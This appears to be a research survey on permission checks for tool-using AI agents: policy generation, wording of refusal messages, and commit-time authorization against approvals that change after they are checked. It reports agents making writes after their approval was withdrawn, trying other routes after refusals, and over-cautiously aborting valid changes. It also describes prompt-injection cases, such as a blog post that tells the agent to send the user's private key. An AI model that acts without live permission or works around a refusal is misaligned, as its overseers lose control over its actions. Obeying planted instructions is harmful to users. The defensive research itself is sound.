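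*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the user check the generated rules. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to summarize three blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. Before the agent uses any tool, a model proposes rules that allow it to fetch the posts and write to that folder but not to run shell commands. The user can edit these rules but can't override the operator's basic ones, such as a ban on reading login keys. One of the posts contains an instruction to send the user's private key to an attacker. The software blocks the command, and the agent goes on to save the summary.

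ClawGuard asks the user to approve any call that the rules neither allow nor forbid. When Zhao and colleagues refused all such requests, agents kept 87.4 percent of their usual task success. With up to three approvals per task, they kept 95.1 percent. ClawGuard raised the average share of attacks prevented from 56.7 to 86.7 percent for instructions hidden in skill files, and from 62.1 to 89.5 percent on a test with poisoned MCP tools. But the researchers refused every approval request in these security tests, so the results correspond to the 87.4 percent success figure. Protection may be lower when users can approve unclear calls, because they may approve an attack.

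*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may also write different policies for similar requests. Its system keeps the policy fixed and has a model answer five standard questions about each call, such as whether the user's request justifies the call's arguments. If a planted note leads the agent to try to send Bob's refund to Eve, the model answers no to that question, and the system warns the agent that the user didn't name Eve. The agent can then send the money to Bob.

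### When the generated policy is wrong

A model that writes a policy before the work begins has to guess what the agent will find, and wrong guesses can cause false denials. In one AgentDojo task, Sapien's policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", taken from the user's request, and refused the action because the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Another check blocked a change to a rent payment because the user had called it a standing order and the bank's records listed it as a one-time payment.

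Handwritten policies can have the same problem. Two of LeanGuard's rules were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and they were the only reason for 164 of the blocked calls.

The denial message is especially important after a false denial, because the agent has a legitimate reason to continue. On Toolathlon, agents needed at most one retry to resolve 84 percent of the actions Sapien blocked. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refused calls were followed by a permitted one, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Tiffany and colleagues explain that the AgentDojo refusals mostly blocked the task's main action, such as changing a payment, which the agent had no other way to complete. They didn't test Sapien with bare refusals, so it is unclear how much the detailed messages helped agents recover.

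An agent that reads the code of the hotel check can see why its call failed, but it can't change the check. Repeating the call is pointless, and trying different names until one passes could lead it to book the wrong hotel. A better refusal message would offer a way to question the rule. The agent could then tell the user that the policy requires one name and the database has another, and the user could approve the booking.

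### Refusals the agent can remedy

LeanGuard's developers sorted the 1,613 policy refusals by what the agent would have needed to do. The messages in this table are illustrations, not LeanGuard's own wording.

| Remedy | Refusals | A useful message |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool of its own | 534 | "That tool belongs to the customer's phone. Use one of your own tools." |
| Change an argument | 252 | "Send the refund to the original payment method." |
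| Take an earlier step | 298 | "Look up the order before changing it." |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 | "Ask the customer to confirm this exchange, then repeat the call." |
| None, already done | 191 | "This change has already gone through. Don't repeat it." |
| None, not allowed | 153 | "This ticket can't be cancelled, even with the customer's approval. Tell the customer." |

The agent could in principle have fixed the cause of about four fifths of these refusals. For those, the message should name the unmet condition and a next step the agent can take.

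Many existing error messages don't give the agent a next step it can take. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examined 3,001 messages from 150 widely used MCP servers and found that only 949 suggested what to do next. Of the 128 suggestions about credentials, permissions and rate limits, 93 required something an agent with only MCP tools can't do, such as editing a configuration file or opening a web page.

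Xu and Wu replayed tasks up to a tool call, made the call fail and gave five OpenAI models different error messages. In one set of tasks, the service rejected a tool until the agent logged in again. When the message gave only the cause, no agent recovered. Adding "Please re-authorize to continue" raised the recovery rate to 28 percent, and naming the login tool raised it to 53 percent.

A suggestion the agent can't follow may be worse than no suggestion. When a login had expired, agents recovered in 82 percent of runs if the error message gave only the cause, but in 45 percent if it also included an instruction to run a terminal command. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75 to 6 percent. It had a login tool that would have fixed the problem, but it usually left the repair to the user.

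Small changes to the wording of a rate-limit message also had a large effect on whether agents recovered. Agents recovered in 6 percent of runs when the message was "Wait before retrying", and in 88 percent when it told them to wait a few seconds and named the call to repeat. The test didn't enforce any wait, so agents would probably do worse under a real rate limit.

The message's position in the conversation may matter too. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that after a temporary error in a tool's output, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases. Software built for the study delivers such errors differently, for instance as a separate note or a new user message. It improved recovery from explicit errors on one benchmark and had no measurable effect on another. An operator who delivers errors as user messages should keep text from outside sources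 out of them, because the agent may treat that text as the user's instructions.

### Final refusals

A refusal message that names the login tool helps an agent whose session has lapsed. But if the operator deliberately withheld the permission, the same detail can be harmful because it encourages the agent to try to get around the limit. Whoever writes the message therefore has to decide first whether the refusal is final.

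A final refusal should make clear what it covers and that changing the arguments or asking the customer won't help. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the intended limit. A user who refuses a request may want the agent to find another approach, such as finishing the job without reading a sensitive file, or may object to the goal itself.

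An email agent told "You may not write to this address" can't tell whether it may ask a colleague to forward the email. "Do not send this report to anyone outside the company, by any route" makes clear that it may not. The refusal should also include what the agent can still do, such as finish the report and tell the user that it hasn't been sent.

Explaining a refusal doesn't necessarily help an agent do more if the refusal is final. In a separate security test, LeanGuard's agents could read data but not change anything, and nobody in the session could give them permission to. The success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, even though the agents received hints. The operator would have had to grant more permissions for the agents to get the work done.

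Agents also differ in how they respond to a final refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that refused, with an explanation, when a question had no answer. On average, three agents declined to answer 83.7 percent of these questions, up from 24.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2 percent, up from 1.4 percent, and usually answered anyway. An instruction in the prompt worked better on those two models, but they still declined only 17.3 percent.

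A refusal blocks only the refused call. Any other instruction in the refusal message, such as not to try another route, is stated but not enforced. The operator therefore has to block the other routes too, or accept that some agents will try them.

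## When permission changes between the check and the action

The refusals so far came from rules that stayed the same while the agent worked. But a manager may withdraw an approval after the agent has read it, or the thing the manager approved may change. The agent can then act without permission even though it checked correctly. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it hadn't.

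In the classic case, a program with special privileges checks that a user may open a certain file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces it with a link to a secret file, which the program then opens.

Permissions have time to change between an agent's check and the action that relies on it, because the model has to read each result and plan the next step. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured an average delay of 1.7 seconds using GPT-4o, now an old model. They judged that 56 of 66 office tasks depended on something that could change during the delay, such as a calendar. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of such plans only from 55 to 53.

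Such a change can happen without an attacker. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a news site where an advertisement loads while the agent is planning a click, so the click lands on the advertisement. A review of security research on coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only these two papers on the problem.

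In both papers, the file, record or page changes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what happens when the permission changes. It proposes "commit-time authorization", in which the service decides, at the moment an action takes effect, whether it is authorized.

### An approval for version 7 of a ticket

Suppose a manager approves a change to ticket 42, which is at version 7. The version number goes up whenever someone edits the ticket. The agent reads the approval, prepares the change and sends it to the ticket service.

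In the meantime, the manager may withdraw the approval while the ticket stays at version 7. Or the ticket may move to version 8, perhaps because a customer has added information that would have changed the manager's decision. Either way, the agent's earlier check was correct, and a preflight query at that moment would have returned a yes, but that yes no longer authorizes the write.

Many web services can catch the second kind of change. The agent sends the version number it last saw along with its write, and the service refuses the write if the current number is different. This check doesn't help when the manager withdraws the approval, because the ticket is still at version 7.

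Checking separately for a live approval and a current version isn't enough either. Suppose the manager gave approval 3 at version 7 and never withdrew it. The ticket then moved to version 8, and the manager gave approval 4 for the new version but later withdrew it. A program that looks for a live approval finds approval 3, and if it then looks for evidence that the manager considered the current version, it finds the record of approval 4. Both checks pass, although the only approval for version 8 has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro constructed this case and doesn't report finding it in a real product.

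### Five conditions that one approval must meet

Under commit-time authorization, the service makes a change only if a single justification meets every condition in the operator's policy. There are five kinds of condition:

- Grant: someone with the authority to approve the change has done so, and the approval is still live.
- Premises: the facts behind the approval still hold, such as the ticket's version.
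- Dependencies: any steps that had to come first are complete.
- Exact binding: the approval covers this change, with the same target, operation and content.
- Eligible path: the part of the workflow that sends the request may still make the change. For example, nobody has cancelled that branch of the work.

Every policy needs a grant and a binding, and the operator decides which other elements matter. In a test that involved publishing code, the policy also used the premises.

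Santos-Grueiro calls each complete set of evidence a candidate, J, and the set of candidates that the agent presents C. If c is the change, σ is the state of the records just before the write and Π is the policy, the guarantee is

commit(c, C) ⇒ ∃ J ∈ C : Valid_Π((σ, c), J),

which means that a change takes effect only if at least one candidate is valid as a whole at that moment.

The words "as a whole" rule out combining approvals 3 and 4. Let vᵢ(J) mean that candidate J meets condition i. Commit-time authorization requires one candidate that meets every condition, ∃J ∀i vᵢ(J), and neither approval does. The two together would pass separate checks, which require only that each condition is met by some candidate, ∀i ∃J vᵢ(J).

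The rule can also prevent a false denial. If two managers have each approved the current version and one withdraws approval, the other's approval is enough. Software that checked only the approval the agent first read would refuse the change if that approval was the one withdrawn.

Real products have violated these conditions. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script even if someone had since rewritten it. In the other 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that Cursor hadn't shown the user. The advisories don't show how common such faults are, because Santos-Grueiro chose ones that fit the problem, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw.

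### Deciding at the write

Checking again just before the action shortens the gap but doesn't close it. Jiang and colleagues built a check that watches a web page while the agent plans, and cancels the click if the page has changed. This reduced the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. Some gap remains because a browser agent can't freeze the page.

A service that controls its own records can lock the relevant ones, check them, make the change and then release the lock, so nobody can withdraw an approval between the check and the change. Engineers call such an indivisible step atomic.

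This is harder when one service holds the approvals and another holds the tickets. Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, handles this with a reservation, a single-use permission that the approval service issues for one exact change to one version of the ticket. The permission expires after a short time, and the ticket service uses it up in the same step as it writes the change.

Santos-Grueiro compared this arrangement with weaker ones in 300 runs. In one case, the approver withdrew the approval just after the software had checked it. With only a version check, the unauthorized change went through in all 15 runs. It also went through every time when the agent's software or a later stage had rechecked both the approval and the ticket. With CommitGate, the approval service did not issue the reservation, so none of the 15 changes went through.

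In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) found the same pattern in a larger set of simulated changes. Checking only beforehand necessarily let through all 4,403 actions that became invalid after the check. Checking the action and its authorization at the time of the write stopped all of these and allowed all 5,899 actions that were still valid.

One agent's request can also invalidate another's permission when the two agents share a budget that covers either request but not both. Peng and Wu (2026) tested this in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* with 256 requests and a budget that covered only 50. About 80 requests got through when the software checked the budget as each one arrived, but exactly 50 did when it checked and updated the budget in one protected step.

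A preflight answer therefore helps with planning, but the service has to decide again at the write.

### Silent changes, notices and a status tool

A service would have fewer unauthorized writes to refuse if agents noticed when they had lost permission. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they notice, using 18 tasks in which an agent reads records, prepares a change and writes it to a service. The prompt permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through the task, usually after the preparation step, the test withdrew the approval or changed another fact that the permission depended on.

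In three separate conditions, the agent received no signal, received a factual notice with the result of its preparation, or could query a status tool at any time. Each model faced 36 permission changes per condition. The table shows how often each model completed the task by making an unauthorized change when no software enforced the rule.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Queried the tool after the change |
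|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's filter for cyber-related requests blocked many of its runs. The filter determined which runs remained, so Fable's figures are hard to compare with the others.

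The numbers in the first column make the agents' behaviour look worse than it was, because for 22 of the 36 permission changes, the agents had no tool that could have revealed the change. For the other 14, reading the record again would have revealed it, but most of these tasks still ended in an unauthorized change. In these 14 cases, GPT made 8 unauthorized changes, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable made 6 in the 11 cases that its provider answered.

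The notice worked very well for the three strongest models. It helped Qwen less, mainly because in 12 of its 15 unauthorized completions, Qwen had requested the write together with the preparation, so the notice couldn't arrive in time.

Only GPT used the status tool routinely, and only GPT benefited much from it. The other models queried it after the change in fewer than half of their runs. Agents may also fail to make other optional queries, including preflight checks, which is another reason to have the harness send them.

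Even a quick notice doesn't help if the model has no turn to read it before the action runs. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause before a write for a person to approve it. After approval, it runs the write without checking whether anything has changed. In tests of such changes, all 28 writes went through without authority, although the models had done nothing wrong after the change. When CommitGate was added, no writes went through without authority.

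An agent can also invalidate its own approval. In another LangChain test, all five models requested two writes at once, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second was no longer valid. LangChain still carried out the second write in all five runs.

Warnings can also make agents too cautious. In a narrower experiment, each model saw the result of a validity check and had to either commit a change or abort it. GPT committed only 4 of 215 invalid changes, but it also aborted all 54 valid ones. Its stated reason was that it needed to check again, which the test didn't allow. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 invalid changes. The commit option was called "safe_commit", which may have influenced the answers.

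### Publishing to staging after a refusal

The most realistic test used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agent had to fix an old bug in Requests, a Python library, then test the fix and publish it to production. The release instructions included a status command and a fallback. If the agent lost approval for production, it was to publish to staging, a separate area for trial releases. Staging had its own approval, which didn't cover production.

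In some runs, the release service silently withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it. In 12 such runs with GPT, Fable and Sonnet, the service checked only that the code repository hadn't changed, and all 12 production releases went through. In another 12, the service also checked the approval at the moment of publication, and no releases went through. The same check allowed all 12 releases whose approval was still valid.

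These totals follow from what the service checked, so what the agents did next is more informative. After the refusal, they published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. None had used the status command before trying to publish. When the agents could see that the approval was gone, they chose staging in all 12 runs.

The result shows that it helps to give agents a permitted alternative in advance. The instructions named the alternative, so it's unclear whether the agents would have found one themselves. An operator who does this should make sure the alternative is harmless, because an agent may use it without asking anyone. Qwen and Gemma rarely finished the task even when nothing changed, so their results show little about how they handle a refusal.

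In the service study's runs with an enforced limit, the agent still had a permitted way to finish after 42 of the 108 changes, though it might have to renew an outdated fact, complete an earlier step or correct the target. After the other 66 changes, it had lost its permission without a replacement, and the right response was to stop. GPT finished with authorization in 30 of the 42 cases, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable's provider refused its other 13 cases.

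A test that checks only the finished work can miss that an agent acted without permission. The unauthorized production releases all contained working fixes. In three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the first change. Four of the models completed every task anyway, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full credit because it checks only the final database.

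### Delay and lost approvals

A complete write with a reservation typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, depending on whether the services ran on one machine or two. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average compared with a simpler program that applied the same policy and also used reservations. That comparison doesn't include the overhead of introducing reservations. Even 57 milliseconds is short compared with the time a model needs to plan a step.

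Refusing legitimate work may be a bigger problem. When 16 programs tried to change the same ticket at once, one succeeded and changed the ticket's version, so the other 15 had to start again. Some of these refusals are necessary, since a second change may conflict with the first. But if an approval depends on the version of the whole ticket, an edit to an unrelated field also cancels it. In another test, the software refused nine harmless changes because its counters covered a whole service. When the policy tracked only the facts relevant to each change, the software allowed all nine and still refused the six invalid ones.

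Human approvals are especially likely to go out of date because people take time to answer. In Peng and Wu's tests, one transfer waited for approval while another drew on the same budget. By the time the person answered and the software checked the budget again, the competing transfer had already used the money. The second check kept spending within the limit, but every approval was void and the reviewer's time was wasted.

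Setting the money aside while the person decided preserved every approval. The software then refused the competing transfer, and that refusal could prove unnecessary if the person later says no. Reserving makes sense for a budget or a stock of goods, where the software can hold back an exact amount.

### Gaps in the guarantee

Santos-Grueiro used a proof checker to confirm that CommitGate's model has the promised properties. The proofs assume that every write goes through the check and that the approval records are accurate. They also assume that the policy lists every fact that matters, because the service can't check a condition that nobody wrote down.

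Shu's results show how much an incomplete list can matter. The design that stopped all 4,403 invalid actions in Shu's own test let through 25 percent of 2,560 attacks in a suite written by Zheng and Yang (2026). The failures mostly involved facts the design didn't track, such as where data had come from. Zheng and Yang's *CONTINUITY* describes a system that carries such information from one component to the next. That system stopped every attack, though it had the advantage of being tested on their own suite.

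Shu also tried a reimplementation of CommitGate's approach, and this version let through 44.5 percent. Santos-Grueiro replies that it used a different policy and a different final check, so the figure is weak evidence about CommitGate itself. In Santos-Grueiro's own tests, CONTINUITY had a gap too. It accepted an approval given at version 7 of a ticket after the ticket had moved to version 8.

Reservations also leave a short gap. If the manager withdraws an approval after the approval service has issued a reservation, the ticket service can still use the reservation until it expires. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but may cause legitimate writes to fail. With a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, almost none of the writes from one busy program finished in time. If withdrawals must take effect immediately, the ticket service has to confirm the approval with the approval service as part of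 the write.

Peng and Wu point out that the interfaces of outside services often can't join a database transaction, and suggest reserving the permission before sending the request. For email, the wrapper could reserve the manager's approval and then hand the message to the mail provider. The provider has no record of the approval, so if the manager withdraws it a moment later, the message will still go out.
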